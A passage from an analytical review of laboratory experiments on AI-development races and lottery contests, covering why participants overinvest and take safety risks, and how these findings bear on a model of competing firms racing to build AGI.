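| Both players chose Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

Fernández Domingos and Han report the first row, and the others come from adding their interaction terms. After two Safe choices, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This effect is just significant when the regression includes the player's choice in round 1 (p = 0.048), but not when it omits that choice (p = 0.113). With a coefficient of −0.296, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57 per cent chance when one step behind.

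Among players who had chosen Unsafe themselves, the sign reverses, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper does not test those two rows separately for significance, but the interaction that reverses the sign is significant in both regressions (p = 0.016 and 0.011), more clearly than the effect in the first row. It was also fairly rare for both players to choose Safe in the same round. Participants chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time overall, so if the two players' choices had been unrelated, both would have chosen Safe in about 18 per cent of rounds.

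These regressions may understate the effect of falling behind. Pham and colleagues point out, for races with more players, that people who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. The leaders then include many people who would choose Unsafe in any position, just as habitual big spenders tended to lead in the best-of-three contests. This pushes the coefficient upwards and could hide a real tendency for laggards to take risks. Including the first-round choice removes some of the bias and makes the coefficient more negative.

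The deeper difficulty is that the gap comes only from the players' own choices. It equals half a step for each extra Unsafe choice one player has made. A player who is behind has faced a rival who chose Unsafe more often, so a response to the gap looks much like a delayed response to the rival's behaviour. It also means little that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points in Pham and colleagues' analysis, because an outright winner must have done so. Assigning a head start at random, as in Kassab and Xie's patent race, would create a gap that doesn't depend on the players' habits.

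Pham and colleagues also sorted participants by how they played. Only 5.6 per cent were in a group that combined copying with catching up, while half were copiers who tended to open with Unsafe. The groups were not very distinct, so the exact shares matter little, but catching up was not the typical pattern.

Evidence from outside the laboratory makes the idea plausible. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero studied professional competitors whose intended risks they could observe directly. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, but those further down the ranking took less. If the same holds in a technology race, a single estimate of how the gap affects risk-taking would miss this pattern.

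Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also chose it more often in later rounds, though the association was only marginally significant once the regression controlled for the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han describe this pattern as early momentum, but it could equally be that some people prefer Unsafe throughout.

### How well the evolutionary model fits

Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population of 100 players instead of assuming that participants worked out an equilibrium. Each player uses one of the four strategies, compares earnings with others and sometimes switches to a more successful strategy. The chance that a player adopts another's strategy follows the same formula as a choice in quantal response equilibrium, with β in place of λ. A higher β means that players respond more strongly to differences in earnings. Players also occasionally switch at random.

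With β = 2, players almost always adopt a strategy that earns 10 units more. According to Pham and colleagues, the model then predicts Unsafe play of 99.2 per cent at the lowest risk, 98.0 per cent at the middle level and 1.9 per cent at the highest. Participants' Unsafe play instead fell between the first two levels, where the model predicts almost no change, and stayed the same between the last two, where it predicts a steep drop.

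The model fits much better with β = 0.01 and more random switching. Even when another strategy earns 10 units more, players then adopt it only 52.5 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han take this as a sign that real behaviour is noisy but has the same strategic structure. The fit only weakly supports that view. If the four strategies were equally common, players in a nine-round race would choose Unsafe exactly half the time at every level of risk, so noise alone gets the model fairly close to the observed 56 to 64 per cent. They also chose the strategies and settings after seeing the data, and had only three treatments to match.

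### What the design can support

Because participants reacted more to their rivals than to the level of risk, Fernández Domingos and Han argue that governments should try to reduce competitive pressure, for example through transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safe development. They also suggest protecting companies that fall behind from the temptation to catch up by taking risks.

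The experiment did not vary competitive pressure. Every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. Testing whether competition makes people choose Unsafe would require changing the prize or comparing the race with a version in which people develop the technology alone. Even a lone developer might often choose Unsafe here, since it pays more than twice as much per round when the other company chooses Safe.

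The case for transparency is uncertain too. Participants could see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time. If people copy what they see, transparency spreads Safe choices in some pairs and Unsafe choices in others. A treatment that hid the rival's choices would show which effect is larger.

The risk in the experiment was also entirely private, since a setback cost the winner their own earnings and left the rival no worse off. Fernández Domingos and Han note that many real safety failures harm other companies or the public. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt someone else, or less careful if others suffered most of the harm.

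Real races also have more than two competitors. Pham and colleagues ran versions with three to five players, but the players were AI language models. The two models they tested showed no steady change in Unsafe play as the group grew, and adding players also changed the round payoffs. In two-player races, the models they compared chose Unsafe from 17 to 83 per cent of the time over the first five rounds, compared with 56 per cent for people. Telling a model to be risk-seeking instead of cautious raised its Unsafe play by 50 percentage points or more. These results are therefore a poor guide to how people would behave in larger groups.

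The experiment is part of a larger project that may go on to test policies directly. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* lists penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements among the measures the researchers intend to test on human participants.

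## Why participants overinvest, and whether AI companies would do the same

The single lottery contest, unlike the AI race experiment, has an exact theoretical prediction, and economists have run it often enough to test competing explanations of overinvestment. Whether companies would also overinvest depends on which explanations are right. For example, if people overinvest because they miscalculate, a company can hire staff to correct the errors, but if they do so because they are competitive, a company may not want to change that in its managers.

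### How much people overinvest in a single contest

Millner and Pratt ran the first lottery contest experiment in 1989. Two participants competed for $8 and should each have invested $2, but on average they invested significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests between equal players and found that participants invested significantly more than predicted in 28 of them. The median overinvestment was 72 per cent, and the range among those 28 studies was 10 to 256 per cent. In some studies participants lost money on average.

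In a two-player contest, wrong guesses about the rival cannot explain overinvestment. If the prize is 100 and the rival invests y, the best reply is √(100y) − y. This reaches its maximum of 25, the equilibrium investment, when the rival also invests 25, so a player who expects the rival to invest any other amount should invest less than 25. Sheremeta makes this argument about contests in general, but it is weaker with more players. In a four-player contest for 120, the equilibrium investment is 22.5, but a player who expects the other three to invest 10 each should invest 30. However many rivals there are, the best reply is never more than a quarter of the prize.

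Overinvestment rises steeply with the number of players. Lim and colleagues, whose experiment Sheremeta describes, found overinvestment of 30 per cent with two players, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. The table converts these rates into shares of the prize.

| | Two players | Four players | Nine players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted investment per player | 25% | 19% | 10% |
| Actual investment per player | 33% | 30% | 33% |
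| Actual total | 65% | 121% | 293% |

Each participant invested about a third of the prize regardless of how many others were competing. Participants in larger groups didn't cut back even though their chances of winning were lower, so nine of them together invested almost three times what the prize was worth.

### Mistakes

If players make mistakes, as in quantal response equilibrium, their average investment depends partly on how large a mistake the rules allow. Sheremeta tested this in 2011 by varying the maximum investment. Four players competed for 120 francs, and without mistakes each was predicted to invest 22.5, whether the limit was 60 or 40. Participants invested 29.3 on average with the higher limit and 21.0 with the lower one. People who picked numbers at random would have averaged 30 and 20.

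A wish to win should have raised investment above 22.5 in both versions, because a limit of 40 is well above that amount. The result therefore supports mistakes as the explanation. However, the limit was also the participants' budget, and people with more money may feel freer to spend it. Tight limits may also explain the two studies in the review that found no significant overinvestment. In one of them, participants could invest at most 20 for a prize of 72.

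Participants also lose little money when they make mistakes in these experiments. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests* (Price and Sheremeta, 2015) used the same four-player contest and paid a dollar for every 60 francs. If the three rivals each invest the equilibrium amount of 22.5 francs, a participant who also invests 22.5 expects to earn 7.5 francs, and one who invests 45 expects to earn 3. Doubling the investment therefore lowers expected earnings by 4.5 francs, or 7.5 cents. Participants also learn slowly from experience because the contest is a lottery, so they sometimes win after a bad decision and often lose after a good one.

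Chowdhury and colleagues removed this source of confusion by dividing the prize in proportion to investment instead of drawing a winner. The equilibrium was the same, but participants came closer to it, and closer still when each additional unit of investment cost more than the last. Dividing the prize also meant that nobody won outright, so part of the improvement may have come from removing the pleasure of winning.

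Companies have more reason than participants to avoid calculation errors. Investing 35 instead of 25 in the two-player contest for 100 costs only 1.7 on average, but if the prize were $10 billion, the same proportional error would cost $170 million. However, participants know the formula that turns investment into a chance of winning, whereas a company has to estimate how much another billion dollars would improve its chances. It also has few opportunities to learn, since it can't run the same race 30 times. Careful analysis should therefore reduce calculation errors more than errors in estimating how investment affects the chance of winning.

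### Wanting to win

In 2010, Sheremeta measured the wish to win for its own sake by asking participants to bid for a prize worth nothing. They had already played 30 rounds for a prize of 120 francs, and they knew they would have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40 per cent bid something. Those who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to invest more when there was money to win (rank correlation 0.31).

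People who bid for a prize worth nothing cannot make money by doing so, but they don't necessarily enjoy winning. They may bid because the experimenter has asked them to, or because they are confused, in which case the same people would overinvest in both tasks. The test could also miss people who enjoy winning only when the prize is worth something.

Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, looked for participants' motives in what they wrote. Their 188 students at Appalachian State University first played a two-player contest for 8 tokens, worth $4. The predicted investment was 2 tokens. Each student then joined a partner to play as a team, and sent the partner a suggested investment and the reasons for it. Students invested 4.0 tokens alone and suggested 4.0 for the team, about twice the predicted amount in both cases.

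Two research assistants sorted the messages by motive. Students who wrote mainly about winning, with little concern for the cost, invested 1.9 tokens more than others when playing alone and suggested 2.4 more for the team. These estimates control for their bids for a worthless prize, their attitudes to risk and several other measures. Only 12 to 15 per cent of students wrote such messages, depending on the assistant, so their extra investment when playing alone accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2 tokens of average overinvestment. Other students may have had the same motive without writing it down.

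The most common messages weighed costs against benefits. One assistant counted 139 such messages and the other counted 85. But the students who wrote them did not invest significantly less than other students, so weighing costs against benefits was not enough to make them invest the right amount.

The wish to win seems likely to persist in a company. Managers may enjoy winning as much as students do, and winning also brings them status and better job offers. Shareholders can punish a manager who wastes money, but only if they can tell a wasteful investment from a sensible one that failed.

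### Wanting to beat the rival

Some people care about earning more than their opponent, which is different from enjoying a win. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 francs, and each values being one franc ahead of the other as much as earning one franc. Each then has a second reason to invest, which is to keep the prize from the rival. In equilibrium, each invests 37.5 francs, compared with 25 if they cared only about their own earnings. If they cared only about the difference in earnings, each would invest 50, and together they would spend the whole prize.

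In one experiment that Sheremeta reviews, 67 per cent of participants behaved as though they wanted to earn more than the others. But this motive cannot explain why overinvestment rises with the number of players. If players cared only about beating their rivals' average, overinvestment would fall from 100 per cent in a group of two to 33 per cent in a group of four and 13 per cent in a group of nine. A fixed pleasure in winning does not explain the rise either, since it would increase investment by the same percentage in groups of every size.

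Participants can overinvest even when the opponent is not a person. In a 2017 experiment by Cox, which Bruner and colleagues describe, participants invested about as much against a robot as against a human. Masiliunas and colleagues found less overinvestment against a computer, but they told participants in advance what the computer would do. Knowing the opponent's choice makes the contest simpler, so fewer mistakes would explain that result at least as well as less rivalry.

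Companies have a commercial reason to care about their relative position, because a rival's success can take away their customers. But keeping those customers is part of the prize, so a firm that takes this into account isn't overinvesting. Personal rivalry between founders would be closer to what the experiments measure.

### Misjudged odds

People often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Baharad and Nitzan applied a standard formula for this bias to lottery contests. With 15 players, each player's predicted investment rises from 6 to 7 per cent of the prize, because a small chance of winning looks better than it is. With two players, it falls from 25 to 13 per cent, because an extra franc seems to make less difference when the chances are near even. The bias therefore predicts underinvestment in two-player contests, where participants usually overinvest.

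Overconfidence is a different error, since it concerns one's own strength. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2024) cites evidence of it among chief executives, fund managers and currency traders, so it doesn't disappear when professionals make the decisions. But overconfident players don't always overinvest. Suppose a player competing for a prize of 100 francs wrongly believes that each franc they invest counts double. If their rival invests 25, that belief should lead them to invest 22.9, slightly less than the 25 a realistic player would invest, because they think they can win with less. If their rival invests 50, they should invest 25, whereas a realistic player would invest 20.7.

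Overconfidence may matter most for companies facing a rival that spends heavily, because it would encourage them to stay in a race that a realistic company would consider nearly lost. But a company that believes it is well ahead might cut back too soon.

### Impulsiveness

*Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (Sheremeta, 2018) tested several of these explanations on the same people in an eight-part experiment. The results gave some support to each, but impulsiveness mattered most. The experiment measured it with the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants who gave the tempting answers invested more. After controlling for this and the other measures, bids for a worthless prize no longer predicted investment.

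Bruner and colleagues found a similar pattern among students playing alone. Students invested 0.27 tokens less for each additional puzzle they solved, out of six, so a student who solved them all would invest about 1.6 tokens less than one who solved none. The link was much weaker, and not significant, for the investments that students suggested to a partner. Having to explain a choice may have made impulsive students more careful, but it did not make the group more careful overall, since the average suggestion was as high as the average investment by students playing alone.

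People who do well on the reflection test may also just be better at arithmetic, and the test doesn't separate that skill from the ability to resist temptation. *Contests with money and time* reports a related experiment in which participants bid either money or extra minutes that they would have to spend in the laboratory. Those who did well on the test made better bids in money but not in time. If the test measured only a general ability to resist temptation, one might expect them to bid better in both.

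Companies usually take time to decide on a major investment, and several people have to approve it. Impulsiveness should therefore matter less than in the laboratory, except where a founder can overrule everyone else or the company has to respond quickly to a rival's announcement.

### Money handed out by the experimenter

Participants usually invest money that the experimenter has just given them, and people may be more careless with it than with money they have earned. Price and Sheremeta tested this with 216 students at Purdue University. Some received $20, while others earned their money by adding up numbers for ten minutes. Those who had earned their money invested 11 to 16 per cent less.

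That effect is too small to explain overinvestment. Even participants who had earned their stake lost money on average. Since an equal share of the prize came to 30 francs, they must have invested more than 30 on average, against a prediction of 22.5. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because much of it disappeared when the analysis controlled for differences such as sex and religiosity. Women invested 25 per cent more than men, and more religious students invested 26 per cent less than others.

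*Contests with money and time* provides another check, because experimenters can give participants money to bid but cannot give them extra time. Participants who bid time also bid more than predicted and ended up worse off than if they had not competed.

In an earlier experiment, Price and Sheremeta found that participants invested less when they received their budget in small amounts every round than when they received it all at the start. A company that raises several years' funding at once is closer to the participants who received all their money at the start, while one that has to return to investors after each stage is closer to those who received it round by round.

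The effect of a larger budget is less obvious. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) ran three-player contests for 180 tokens with 267 students in England. The predicted investment was 40 tokens whatever the budget.

| Budget per round | Average investment | Overinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46 | 16% |
| 180 | 70 | 74% |
| 540 | 46 | 15% (not significant) |

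A larger budget allows larger mistakes, so mistakes can explain why investment rose between the first two budgets but not why it then fell. Baik and colleagues suspected that participants with 540 tokens already had so much that another 180 mattered less to them. To test this, they gave another group a budget of 180 and a separate fixed payment that participants could not invest. On average, this group also invested less than participants with a budget of 180 alone, and about as much as those with 540.

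Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017) reanalyzed the data from Sheremeta's review in a comment also titled *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. They found the same rise and fall, whereas Sheremeta had found only a rise.

AI developers probably resemble participants with the middle budget more than those with the largest. The largest budget made participants cautious because the prize was only a third of what they already had. A company that expects the prize to exceed its own current value doesn't have that reason to hold back. The people who decide how much to spend may also not feel that the company's budget is their own wealth. Price and Sheremeta add that a tight budget is unlikely to restrain companies, because they can borrow.

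### Experience, teams and who chooses to compete

Practice reduces overinvestment but doesn't eliminate it. In Price and Sheremeta's experiment, investment fell gradually over 30 rounds but was still well above the prediction at the end. Some overinvestment also remained in other experiments where participants had a long time to learn.

Teams make somewhat better decisions than individuals. In an experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang, pairs who could discuss their choice invested less than individuals, and their investments varied less. In Bruner and colleagues' contests, students reduced their investment only slightly, from 4.0 to 3.8 tokens, after reading a partner's suggestion. Those partners sent each other only one message each. A company's board would discuss the decision at more length, but if its members all want to win, they may just reassure one another.

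These students also expected others to invest heavily, guessing on average that their individual opponent would invest 3.9 tokens. Against such an opponent, investing 2 tokens earns about 0.7 on average and investing 4 earns less than 0.1. Bruner and colleagues estimate that students' investment peaks at a guess of about 6.5 tokens, whereas the best reply peaks at a guess of 2. They describe the relation between guesses and investments as consistent with the best reply because it rises and then flattens, but over most of the range, students who expected their opponent to invest more also invested more themselves, when they should have invested less. The same could happen in a company that treats a rival's budget as a target to match.

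The people who run AI companies have also chosen to compete. Dohmen and Falk found in 2011 that participants who preferred a contest to a fixed payment were less averse to risk, more productive and more optimistic than those who didn't. Sheremeta reports that risk-averse and loss-averse participants invest less in lottery contests. Students in an experiment have to play whether or not they like contests, so the samples include many cautious people who would never found a company. In this respect, student samples may understate how much companies overinvest.

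### How the conditions of AI developers differ

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The laboratory experiments used similar numbers of competitors. If companies cut back as little as participants did when the number of rivals rose, four or five companies could together spend more than the prize is worth. However, Zou and Cai found that in contests with several rounds, extra rivals also cause more of the trailing players to quit.

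AI developers usually know less about the gap between themselves and their rivals than participants do. They can test a rival's released products but have to guess what it has not released and how fast it is progressing. In Hudja and colleagues' search contests, leaders with a modest score were twice as likely to keep searching in the middle of the contest when they couldn't see that they were ahead. Uncertainty may keep a leading company spending when it would spend less if it knew it was ahead. It may also keep a laggard in the race longer, since the laggard can't be sure it has lost.

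Outside funding also affects who stays in the contest. A participant who has spent the whole budget must stop, but a company that is behind can continue as long as investors believe it might recover, even if its own managers have doubts. Investors can also withdraw support from a company that would prefer to continue, whereas nobody could overrule the participants in these experiments.

An AI company that comes second can still sell its product, so the prize may be easier to share than in most experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues' results suggest that dividing the prize reduces overinvestment. Participants also invest close to the predicted amount in rank-order tournaments, where chance affects each player's output and each extra unit of effort usually costs more than the last, as extra research often does. But a company that expects the first advanced system to bring a lasting monopoly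 would still see the race as winner-take-all.

In the AI race experiment, a setback harmed only the winner. A real accident could also harm losing companies and the public, so a company might take too much risk even if it calculated its own interests perfectly.

Finally, companies can talk about slowing down. Laboratory contestants who can communicate often agree to invest almost nothing. In experiments by Kimbrough and colleagues, participants often avoided a contest by tossing a coin for the prize, even when nothing bound them to accept the result. But each side could see at once whether the other had kept its word. A company that agrees to pause may be unable to check whether its rival has paused too, and if the rival hasn't, the company is like a participant who invests nothing while the opponent keeps playing. Competition law can also restrict what the two companies may agree on.

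### A model of the race to AGI

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyzes a race in which companies that act rationally may still endanger everyone. The companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

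If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI rather than gain, but races anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that companies race "because other firms are racing". A catastrophe would hurt a company that stayed out as much as one that took part.

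A made-up example, simpler than the published model, shows how this can happen. Each of n firms puts a share of its budget into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all the speed in the industry. If the first firm put 20 per cent of its budget into speed, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and so on in proportion. The first firm earns 100 if there is no disaster. If there is one, every firm loses 100. In equilibrium, each firm puts this share of its budget into speed:

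(n − 1) / (3n − 1)

which is also the chance of disaster.

| | Two firms | Three firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Expected earnings per firm | 20 | 0 | −14 |
| Expected earnings of a firm that stops alone | −20 | −25 | −29 |

With five firms, each expects to lose 14. A firm that stopped while the others carried on would lose 29, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face the disaster. All five would be better off if they slowed down together.

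A binding promise by one firm can help even if the other makes no promise. Suppose one of two firms commits to spending only 10 per cent of its budget on speed. The other firm's best reply is then about 15 per cent instead of 20, since it has less to fear from being slow. The chance of disaster falls to 13 per cent. The firm that made the promise expects to earn 22 and its rival 38, compared with 20 each without the promise. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that commitments improve welfare in some circumstances.

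In their model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many companies but increase it when there are few.

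The effect of competition depends on how a model represents danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analyzed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more competitors makes the players less reckless. Evidence that people overinvest in contests cannot show which model fits AI better.

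### Adding laboratory behavior to the model

The experiments did not test the AGI model, so applying their results to AI companies is inference. The comparison is also inexact, because a participant who overinvests keeps less money, whereas a company in the model has a fixed budget and can spend more on speed only by spending less on safety. If companies overinvest by moving money from safety to speed, AGI becomes more dangerous however many companies there are. If they overinvest by raising more money from outside, the model's result about resources applies, and AGI could become safer when there are few companies.

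The made-up example gives a rough idea of how much two kinds of behavior could matter. The first is a wish to win. If that alone explained the median overinvestment in Sheremeta's review, participants would value a prize of 100 as if it were 172. The second is a weak response to danger. Participants in the AI race experiment chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. In an extreme version, a firm would ignore the loss of 100 and care about a disaster only because it would lose the prize.

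| Chance of disaster | Two firms | Three firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Winning feels worth 172 | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| Firms ignore the loss of 100 | 33% | 40% | 44% |

A wish to win also means that fewer firms are enough to make the race unprofitable. Three firms break even in the original example, but if winning feels worth 172, each expects to lose 6 in money. Ignoring the loss has a larger effect, but it is less certain that firms would do so, because a setback in the experiment cost a participant a few pounds at most, and people may respond differently to a possible catastrophe.

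Random mistakes would increase the danger in this example because firms that chose at random would put 50 per cent into speed on average, and the equilibrium shares are all well below that. If the equilibrium share were 80 per cent, the same mistakes would make AGI safer.

Laggards who refuse to quit would keep the number of competitors high. If two of five firms ought to drop out but stay, the chance of disaster in the example is 29 per cent instead of 25. Leaders who slow down too late would also add to the danger, because a company with a safe lead could otherwise spend more on safety. Many leaders in Kassab and Xie's patent race kept investing the maximum when they no longer needed to.

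Not every departure from equilibrium suggests more danger. Participants in single contests barely responded to the number of rivals. If companies are equally insensitive, adding competitors would shift less money from safety to speed than the model predicts, and mergers would shift less back.

Participants in the AI race experiment tended to repeat their rival's last choice, and this kind of copying could help or hurt the firms. If the second firm in the example copied a promise to put only 10 per cent into speed, the chance of disaster would fall to 10 per cent and each firm would expect to earn 35. The firm that moved first would then gain more than it does against a rival that calculates its best reply. But a firm that copies would also follow a rival that speeds up. If both firms ended up putting 40 per cent into speed, the chance of disaster would double to 40 per cent and each would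 expect to lose 10.
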